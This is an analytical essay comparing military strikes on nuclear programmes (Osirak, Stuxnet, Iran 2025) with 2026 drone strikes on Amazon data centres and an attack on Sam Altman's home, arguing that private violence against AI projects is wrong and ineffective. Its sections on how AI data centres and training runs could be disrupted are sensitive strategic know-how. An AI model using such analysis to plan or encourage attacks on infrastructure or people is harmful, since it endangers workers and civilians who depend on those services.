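People who call the raid on Osirak a success point out that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States in 1991. Without the reactor, Iraq had to enrich uranium instead of making plutonium, and it found enrichment very difficult. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, put the delay at up to 15 years.

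In *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq* (2005), the political scientist Dan Reiter argued that the raid on Osiraq did not substantially delay Iraq's nuclear programme, because the reactor was a poor source of plutonium. He collected estimates of how much plutonium it could have made. Even a very sophisticated bomb, which Iraq may not have been able to build, needs about 5 kg.

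| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
| --- | --- | --- |
| CIA | 1 kg | 5 years |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |

Israel, the attacker, had the highest estimate, eight times the CIA's. All four estimates also assume that Iraq could have made plutonium undisturbed. French technicians worked at the site continuously and international inspectors visited regularly, so Reiter thinks they would have noticed plutonium production and that France would then have cut off the fuel. He adds that by 1991 Iraq had not solved several bomb design problems unrelated to Osirak. Iraq would probably not have had a bomb that year even if Israel had not attacked the reactor.

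Iraq's response is the stronger argument against the raid. In September 1981 Saddam brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, a leading nuclear physicist he had imprisoned, to work on a secret weapons programme that Jafar later ran. Reiter reports that Iraq's nuclear programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million before the raid to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion after it. These figures may be unreliable because they don't come from Iraqi archives. Khidhir Hamza, a physicist who had left the programme and the country, gave the same figures in an interview, and a former weapons inspector who had written with Hamza came to believe that he exaggerated his experiences.

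*Revisiting Osirak* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2011), a history based on new Iraqi sources, including interviews with the scientists, provides better evidence for the same conclusion. Braut-Hegghammer describes Iraq's pursuit of a bomb before the raid as "both directionless and disorganized". The attack led Saddam to start a secret weapons programme, though it also forced his scientists to use a slower technical method. A decade later Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb. Carpenter and Grufman quote her verdict that the effects were mixed but that the most important was "a transformation and intensification" of Iraq's efforts.

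Israel's raid on Osirak seems to have brought forward Iraq's decision to start a secret nuclear weapons programme. The reactor was unlikely to lead to a bomb, and after losing it Iraq put far more effort into a programme that nobody was monitoring. Iraq's work might not have stayed disorganised even without the raid. Saddam had been telling aides since 1978 that he needed nuclear weapons, and he might have started a secret programme later, once he realised how little Osirak could give him.

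The raid also misled outsiders about what Iraq was doing. Iraq stayed in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, let inspectors confirm that Osirak was in ruins, and enriched uranium elsewhere. In June 1983, almost two years after the secret programme began, the CIA still saw no identifiable nuclear weapons programme in Iraq. American bombing in 1991 missed large parts of the programme because the United States did not know about them. International inspectors dismantled what was left, which they could do only because Iraq had lost the war that Saddam started by invading Kuwait.

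Not every target recovers in this way. In 2007 Israel bombed a reactor in Syria that North Korea had helped to design, and the Arms Control Association cites this as a case where an attack can end a programme because the country lacks the scientists to rebuild. *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief by Braut-Hegghammer, similarly argues that a country at an early stage may decide that starting again is too expensive, while one that has mastered the technology can rebuild quickly and has more reason to want a deterrent. The leading AI companies are closer to the country that has mastered the technology.

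### Why nobody agrees about Stuxnet

Stuxnet was a computer worm that damaged centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium, at Iran's Natanz plant. Security researchers discovered it in 2010, and most analysts believe the United States and Israel made it. That December, the Institute for Science and International Security's *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant* linked the worm to Iran's removal of about 1,000 machines. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad admitted only that a software attack had caused problems for "a limited number of our centrifuges".

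Estimates of how long Stuxnet delayed Iran's nuclear programme range from years to no time at all. Infosecurity Magazine's *Did Stuxnet help rather than hinder Iran's nuclear program?* cites the security company Kaspersky Lab's view that the worm may have set Iran back by five years or more. The Arms Control Association thought that cyberattacks on the centrifuges had delayed Iran by only months. According to a follow-up report by the Institute for Science and International Security, quoted in Dawn, the worm slowed the enrichment plant's expansion but did not "even delay the continued buildup" of low-enriched uranium.

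Assessments of the attack differ partly because some measure its effect on output and others its effect on Iran's room to expand. Iran had deployed about 9,000 centrifuges. Losing 1,000 of them to the worm, roughly 11%, had no visible effect on output because the plant could go on producing uranium with the others. But Iran may have had materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 machines in total, according to the institute's follow-up report in the Iran Times, and ordinary breakdowns had already destroyed about 1,000. On those figures, Iran could have built another 2,000 to 5,000 without the worm but only 1,000 to 4,000 with it, a reduction of between a fifth and a half.

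Analysts also had to guess at the cause, because centrifuges of that type broke often and a count of the machines Iran removed doesn't show why each one failed. Barzashka (2013), in *Are Cyber-Weapons Effective?*, called the evidence of damage circumstantial and inconclusive, and suggested that the worm may even have benefited Iran. Physics Today's *Stuxnet may have helped more than harmed Iran's nuclear program* (2013) summarises her reasons: the worm revealed weaknesses that would otherwise have stayed hidden, and Iran had more centrifuges afterwards than before. The second reason is weaker, because Iran might have had even more centrifuges without the attack.

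A state that secretly sabotaged an AI project would have the same trouble judging the result. Training runs also fail for ordinary reasons, and companies rarely explain why they fall behind schedule. The state might not know whether it had delayed the project by a year or a week, or had only prompted its rival to improve security.

### The strikes on Iran in June 2025

Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites on 13 June 2025, and the United States joined on 22 June, striking Fordow, Natanz and Isfahan. President Trump said the sites were "obliterated". Within days, the press obtained a preliminary assessment in which the Pentagon's intelligence agency estimated that the strikes had delayed Iran's nuclear programme by a few months. The CIA's director said Iran would need years to rebuild several key sites, and a Pentagon spokesman later estimated the delay at one to two years. Rafael Grossi,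 who heads the International Atomic Energy Agency, thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

Grossi's and the CIA's estimates could both have been right, because running a few centrifuges again is much easier than rebuilding a whole industry. A country that wants one bomb quickly may need only those few centrifuges.

The most worrying unknown is what happened to the uranium Iran had already enriched. Before the attack, Iran had about 440 kg at 60% purity, enough for around ten bombs if enriched further. It suspended cooperation with the inspectors in July, and in November they still could not verify where the stockpile was or how much had survived. As in Iraq, the bombing damaged equipment but left outsiders knowing less about the programme.

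The United States and Israel were at war with Iran again by the end of February 2026, so nobody can now know how long the 2025 strikes alone would have held Iran back. Long before either war, the Arms Control Association had warned that a state that attacked Iran might have to do so several times unless Iran gave up its programme and let inspectors confirm it.

### Amazon's data centres in the Gulf

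On 1 March 2026, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services data centres in the United Arab Emirates. Another strike damaged a third site, in Bahrain. Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, reported that these were believed to be the first deliberate air strikes on data centres in any conflict.

Amazon groups its data centres into zones. The Emirates lost two of its three zones, and Bahrain lost one. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE* lists some of the customers affected: the ride-hailing and delivery company Careem, two payments firms, the data company Snowflake and several large banks. The strikes therefore harmed people who had no part in the war, such as those trying to pay a bill or order a meal.

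Many of these services recovered quickly by moving. Within days, EnterpriseAM, a news site that was itself an AWS customer, reported that Careem and others were running again and that services were returning as they moved to data centres in Europe, the United States and Asia, although one bank's app and contact centre were still down. The disruption stayed local, as Chan (2026) noted at the time in *Iran's revenge*, whereas earlier AWS software faults had interrupted services around the world.

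Repairing the buildings took far longer. At the end of April, 37 AWS services in the Emirates were still disrupted, and Amazon expected repairs to take several more months (Khaleej Times, *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*, 2026). On 15 September, Amazon said it could not restore its Bahrain region or one of the three Emirati zones, and customers who had kept data only in that Emirati zone had lost it permanently. *AWS 'Unable To Restore' Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) adds that Amazon was replacing the equipment but gave no date for restoring service. Later attacks caused some of the delay. Iran hit the sites several times, according to Tom's Hardware's *Amazon's Middle East data centers damaged by Iran drone and missile attacks*.

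So physical damage to a data centre can last more than six months, even when one of the world's richest companies owns it. But most customers had resumed their work elsewhere, using backups or data they could still reach. The attacks didn't visibly slow Amazon either. Its cloud business took in $42.2 billion in the second quarter, and the company planned to spend $220 billion in 2026, mostly on new infrastructure.

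None of this shows whether an attack could stop AI training. Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they had attacked Amazon because it supported the American military. The military does use AWS, including to run Anthropic's Claude for some intelligence work, but it isn't known whether the strikes interrupted any of that. The strikes damaged two of Amazon's 39 cloud regions, and the reported losses were in banking, payments and other cloud services. Anthropic, which gets compute from Amazon, announced Mythos in April and released Fable 5 in June, as one would expect if its models were training somewhere else.

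A large training run would also be harder to move than a bank's app. It needs many thousands of advanced chips working together, and an AWS business partner told Haranas that computing capacity is already scarce. A developer that lost its main training site might wait months for a replacement, while Careem needed only days.

### How AI differs from uranium enrichment as a target

**Copying of knowledge** makes an AI project harder to stop than a nuclear weapons programme. An AI company's most valuable product is a file that it can copy and keep in several countries, whereas a centrifuge plant's is enriched uranium, which nobody can copy. The methods for making the next model are in documents and in researchers' heads, as they were in Iraq, where the scientists survived the loss of the reactor and began working on another route to a bomb. An attack may also encourage a company to store its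 models in more places, which would give thieves more chances to steal them.

How quickly a target can be rebuilt depends on whether suppliers will sell the replacements. Iraq never replaced Osirak because France refused, and Syria could not replace its reactor on its own. Amazon can order new servers as soon as it has somewhere to put them, and the new chips will probably be better than the ones it lost. A country that cannot freely buy advanced chips would recover more slowly, so an attack would do more harm to a project already under export controls.

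An attack on the leading AI company would delay the frontier by only about the length of that company's lead over its rivals, which is usually a few months, even if the company needed a year to rebuild. Iraq's bomb programme was different because no rival was ready to complete the same work.

An attacker's greatest advantage is that a project's equipment is concentrated in large data centres, which are hard to hide, whereas Iran built some of its enrichment halls underground. This advantage may not last beyond the first attack. Reiter found that Iraq, Iran and North Korea all learned from Osirak to disperse and conceal their nuclear sites. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers* reported that the Emirates began to consider putting data centres underground after the drone strikes. Israel could end Iraq's work on plutonium by hitting one reactor, but several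 companies in more than one country are building frontier AI, and a state would have to attack all of them to get the same result.

Civilian dependence on data centres weighs against attacking them, both morally and legally. Osirak was not yet running in 1981, so no household or hospital relied on it. Data centres serve banks, shops and governments, often from the same buildings that serve an army. The laws of war allow attacks on a site that makes an effective contribution to military action, but they forbid an attack if the expected harm to civilians is excessive compared with the military advantage. A site used only for training AI models would have few outside customers, so this objection would be weaker if the attacker could tell what the site was for.

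Civilians might still suffer most of the harm, since a company short of compute can cut its customers' use before it cuts training. Suppose a developer uses 20% of its compute to train its next model and 80% to serve customers, and an attack destroys 30% of the total. If the surviving chips are suitable for training, the company can keep the whole 20% for the new model and cut its customers' share from 80% to 50% of the original total. The customers would then lose more than a third of their service.

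## The attack on Sam Altman's home and the case against private violence

States carried out the attacks on nuclear sites and on Amazon's data centres, but the suspect in the attack on Sam Altman's home is a private individual. Prosecutors say the 20-year-old man from Texas attacked the OpenAI chief executive's San Francisco home in the early hours of 10 April 2026, intending to kill him. A small fire broke out at the gate. The man then allegedly went to OpenAI's headquarters, tried to break in and threatened to burn the building down. Police arrested him. Associated Press (2026) reported that nobody was injured at either place.

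The SF District Attorney's *Texas Man Charged With Two Counts of Attempted Murder* (2026) also lists a charge of attempted arson. The second attempted murder count concerns a security guard at the house. The state charges carry between 19 years and life in prison. Federal prosecutors separately charged him with attempting to destroy property and possessing an unregistered firearm.

He pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Later that month a judge kept him in custody as a danger to the public, while accepting that he might be seriously mentally ill, according to Courthouse News. His lawyers say he was suffering from acute psychosis. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes one of them calling the case "a property crime at best". ABC7 San Francisco (2026) reported that on 8 July a judge set the preliminary hearing, which tests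 whether there is enough evidence for a trial, for 19 August. The allegations remain unproved.

### What the attack changed

The attack had no visible effect on OpenAI's work, and the company began releasing GPT-5.6 in June. Within hours of the attack, Altman published a blog post that called fear about AI justified and asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics".

AI companies are spending millions of dollars on protecting their executives, according to Il Post's *Le minacce contro le aziende di AI sono in aumento* (2026). Five days after the attack, a man got into Anthropic's headquarters with an envelope for an executive who, he said, was at risk of being killed. Liferaft, a company that monitors the web for corporate clients, found that threats against AI executives and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May. Liferaft sells protection against such threats,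 and the rise may have started before the attack in April, so its figure doesn't measure the attack's effect. Spending on security was already growing, with nearly 40% of the main technology companies reporting that they paid for executives' protection in 2025, up from about 27% four years earlier.

The campaign groups PauseAI and Stop AI both condemned the attack and said that the suspect had never been a member. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) acknowledged that he had joined its public Discord server about two years earlier. None of the 34 messages he posted there contained an explicit call to violence, though moderators had flagged one as ambiguous. Stop AI said that he had also joined its forum, asked whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when the answer was yes.

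Goldman (2026) reported in *Pause AI and Stop AI* that OpenAI told staff to shelter in place in November 2025, after callers warned police that a Stop AI co-founder was threatening to murder people at the company's offices. He had allegedly assaulted another Stop AI leader in a dispute in which he reportedly suggested abandoning nonviolence, and he was still missing the following April. Stop AI said it had removed him and the other co-founder, Guido Reichstadter, in 2025 and had always been nonviolent. Holly Elmore, PauseAI's American director, said she had expelled both men from her organisation earlier because they wanted to break the law in their protests.

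### Why it would be wrong even if it worked

Somebody who tries to kill an AI executive has decided alone that another person should die because of what that person's company might do. The target has no chance to answer the evidence, and the killing can't be undone if the attacker is wrong. Such an attack also terrorises other people who work in AI, who may wonder whether their own homes are next. After the attack, Altman published a photograph of his husband and their toddler, hoping it might dissuade the next attacker.

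The right to protect other people by force normally covers only force that is necessary to stop an imminent threat. A defender of such violence could appeal to this right, but the danger from superintelligence is a forecast, and well-informed people disagree enormously about how likely it is. People can also act on it lawfully, as campaigners did in 2026 through lawsuits, protests and bills. Killing an executive would leave the danger in place if the company carried on without him, and in that case the killing could not be justified as defence.

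Sincere belief is not enough to justify violence either. People have murdered doctors who performed abortions, believing that they were saving many lives. A rule that let people kill whenever they were sincerely convinced of a great danger would have permitted those murders. The blogger thezvi, who has long warned about AI, allows no exceptions in *Political Violence Is Never Acceptable*, writing that violence "would be immoral even if it were effective".

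### Replacement, discredit and repression

OpenAI's board replaced Altman within days in 2023, so losing a leader does not necessarily stop a project. Attacking researchers is no more likely to work. Assassinations did not stop Iraq's Osirak project, even though Iraq had far fewer experts than the AI industry has.

Violence also takes time and trust away from lawful campaigners. Elmore was on her way to Washington to prepare a demonstration and meet members of Congress when reporters began asking her about the attack. She told Goldman that she felt "really smeared" by the supposed connection. Some Silicon Valley figures accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026).

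The damage to the wider movement seems to have been temporary. Hundreds of people marched to AI companies' offices in July, and Jacob Coxon's warning reached a huge audience in September. Nobody had died in the April attack, and the main groups had condemned it at once. The Future of Life Institute called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" the same day in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026). If someone had been killed, or if the groups had responded more slowly, the movement might have suffered far more harm.

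Repression is harder to measure, because governments and companies rarely say why they start watching someone. In *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company* (2026), the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California said it would treat the attack as domestic terrorism if the evidence showed an attempt to change public policy or coerce officials. In September, Krištopaitytė reported in *Anthropic is developing a surveillance system to track anti-AI activists* (2026) that Anthropic listed activism as a "global threat". It is unclear whether the April attack had anything to do with this. But every attack gives a company a better reason to monitor its critics, and peaceful protesters would come under the same surveillance.

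### What research on violent campaigns found

Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan, in *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that tried to overthrow a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. The mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time, and the violent ones 26%. Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to size. The average nonviolent campaign had about 200,000 participants, roughly four times as many as the average violent one, because many more people are able and willing to join a strike or a march than an armed group. A large campaign is also more likely to include friends and relatives of the officials and soldiers the government relies on.

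These figures come from historical campaigns rather than an experiment, so the choice of methods may not explain the whole difference. People may take up arms where peaceful protest is hopeless, and those campaigns would fail more often whatever methods they used. Chenoweth and Stephan tried to adjust for this statistically, but they could not measure everything that makes a government hard to defeat. Nonviolence also doesn't guarantee success. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth found that fewer than 34% of nonviolent revolutions since 2010 had succeeded, compared with 8% of violent ones.

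A "mainly nonviolent" movement can also include a good deal of rioting. Mohammad Ali Kadivar and Neil Ketchley (2018) studied 103 undemocratic countries between 1990 and 2004 and found that riots were associated with political liberalisation, which is evidence against the idea that any violence ruins a popular movement. The finding has little bearing on planned killing, since the rioters were unarmed crowds, usually alongside much larger peaceful protests.

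Max Abrahms studied something closer to political murder in *Why Terrorism Does Not Work* (2006). He identified 42 policy goals among the 28 groups that the US State Department had designated as foreign terrorist organisations since 2001, and found that the groups had achieved three of them, or 7%. The least successful groups were those that attacked civilians more often than they attacked soldiers. Abrahms suggests that people who see attacks on civilians conclude that the attackers want to destroy their society, and so see no point in making concessions. But he counted only stated political goals, and terrorists can fail at those while still attracting recruits and publicity.

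### The radical flank effect

Violence by a movement's extreme wing might still help its moderates. The radical flank effect is the way an extreme wing helps or harms the moderate wing. After the April attack, an interviewee told KRDO, a local news outlet, that it was "not unusual" for movements like the one against AI to produce an extreme wing.

In *Black Radicalization and the Funding of Civil Rights* (1984), the sociologist Herbert Haines found that moderate civil rights organisations received much more money from outside donors between 1957 and 1970, as other parts of the movement became more radical. He argued that this radicalisation led donors to see the moderates as the people to support. The movement also became better known in those years, among other changes, so the timing alone cannot prove his explanation.

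Experiments can separate the causes better. In *Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (2022), Brent Simpson, Robb Willer and Matthew Feinberg gave 2,772 people in two online studies descriptions of animal rights or climate groups. People supported a moderate group more if they had also read about a group with radical tactics, apparently because the moderates looked reasonable by comparison. Reading about a group with radical demands but moderate tactics did not have this effect. But participants read only a few paragraphs about separate groups. After a real attack, opponents try hard to persuade the public that the groups are linked, as PauseAI discovered.

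Evidence from elections is less encouraging for radicals. Omar Wasow, in *Agenda Seeding* (2020), studied Black-led protests in the United States between 1960 and 1972. Counties near nonviolent protests moved toward the Democrats by 1.6 to 2.5%. To estimate the effect of violent protests in 1968, he used rainfall, which keeps people off the streets but should not otherwise affect their votes months later. He found that the violence probably moved white voters toward the Republicans by 1.5 to 7.9%, enough to decide that year's presidential election.

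A riot can have the opposite effect locally. Ryan Enos, Aaron Kaufman and Melissa Sands (2019) compared voting in Los Angeles before and after the 1992 riot and found that support for spending on public schools rose, though the rioters had not campaigned for it. Many voters seem to have taken the unrest as a sign that the city had neglected their neighbours.

Armed movements may harm peaceful campaigns mainly by discouraging people from joining them. Chenoweth and Kurt Schock (2015) examined just over 100 nonviolent campaigns, some of which coincided with an armed movement fighting for similar goals. They found that the armed movements had no consistent direct effect on whether the peaceful campaigns succeeded, but campaigns that coincided with one tended to attract fewer participants, which made success less likely.

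These results carry over only partly to AI. Campaigns against governments win when enough people stop cooperating, but most opponents of AI do not work for the companies and so have little cooperation to withdraw. A fallen government also cannot keep ruling from another country, whereas an AI project's rivals abroad could continue if it were stopped. The violent campaigns in Chenoweth and Stephan's data were armed movements with thousands of members, so they are weak evidence about one person acting alone. The civil rights studies are a better comparison in one respect, because the protesters wanted new laws from an elected government. They suggest that violence can change what voters care about, but that the attackers cannot control how voters' concerns change.

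### Whether fear of extinction commits anyone to violence

Many people who believe AI will kill everyone reject violence, first of all on moral grounds. Critics sometimes argue that they must be insincere, because anyone who really held that belief would be willing to kill to prevent those deaths. But killing someone would contradict their reason for opposing AI, which is that it might kill people. PauseAI says it exists because everyone deserves to be safe, "including Sam Altman and his loved ones".

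The argument also assumes that violence would reduce the danger. thezvi thinks that "nothing hurts your cause more", and Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants states to enforce a ban by force if necessary, says that private violence cannot stop AI. If an attack raised the chance of extinction by just 0.01 percentage points, for example by making a treaty less likely, the expected toll would be 800,000 of the 8 billion people now alive. Someone who believes that AI threatens extinction has more reason than anyone to avoid an act that might backfire, and the unilateralist's curse is a further reason to distrust one person's judgment that it wouldn't.

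Most believers want a pause that governments, companies and rival countries all accept. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* argues for pursuing it through open and respectful discussion. Threats would make that harder, because people who fear for their safety are unlikely to meet their critics or admit publicly that the critics have a point.

Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who writes critically about these groups, told Goldman that apocalyptic warnings can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even if nobody calls for violence. This is plausible, because a frightened person may draw conclusions that the people giving the warnings didn't intend. But the April case is weak evidence for it while the role of the suspect's mental illness is in dispute. AI executives have also spent years predicting that their products will transform society, perhaps catastrophically,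 and Il Post suggests that this contributed to the hostility toward them.

If the danger is real, keeping quiet about it would also do harm. Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, thought it wrong to blame violence on the existence of groups that want to regulate or pause AI. He advised engaging with them, because ignoring people's concerns can cause resentment and push some toward extreme acts. Valerie Sizemore, one of Stop AI's leaders, said the attack made nonviolent organising more important, "to give people something other than violence to do".
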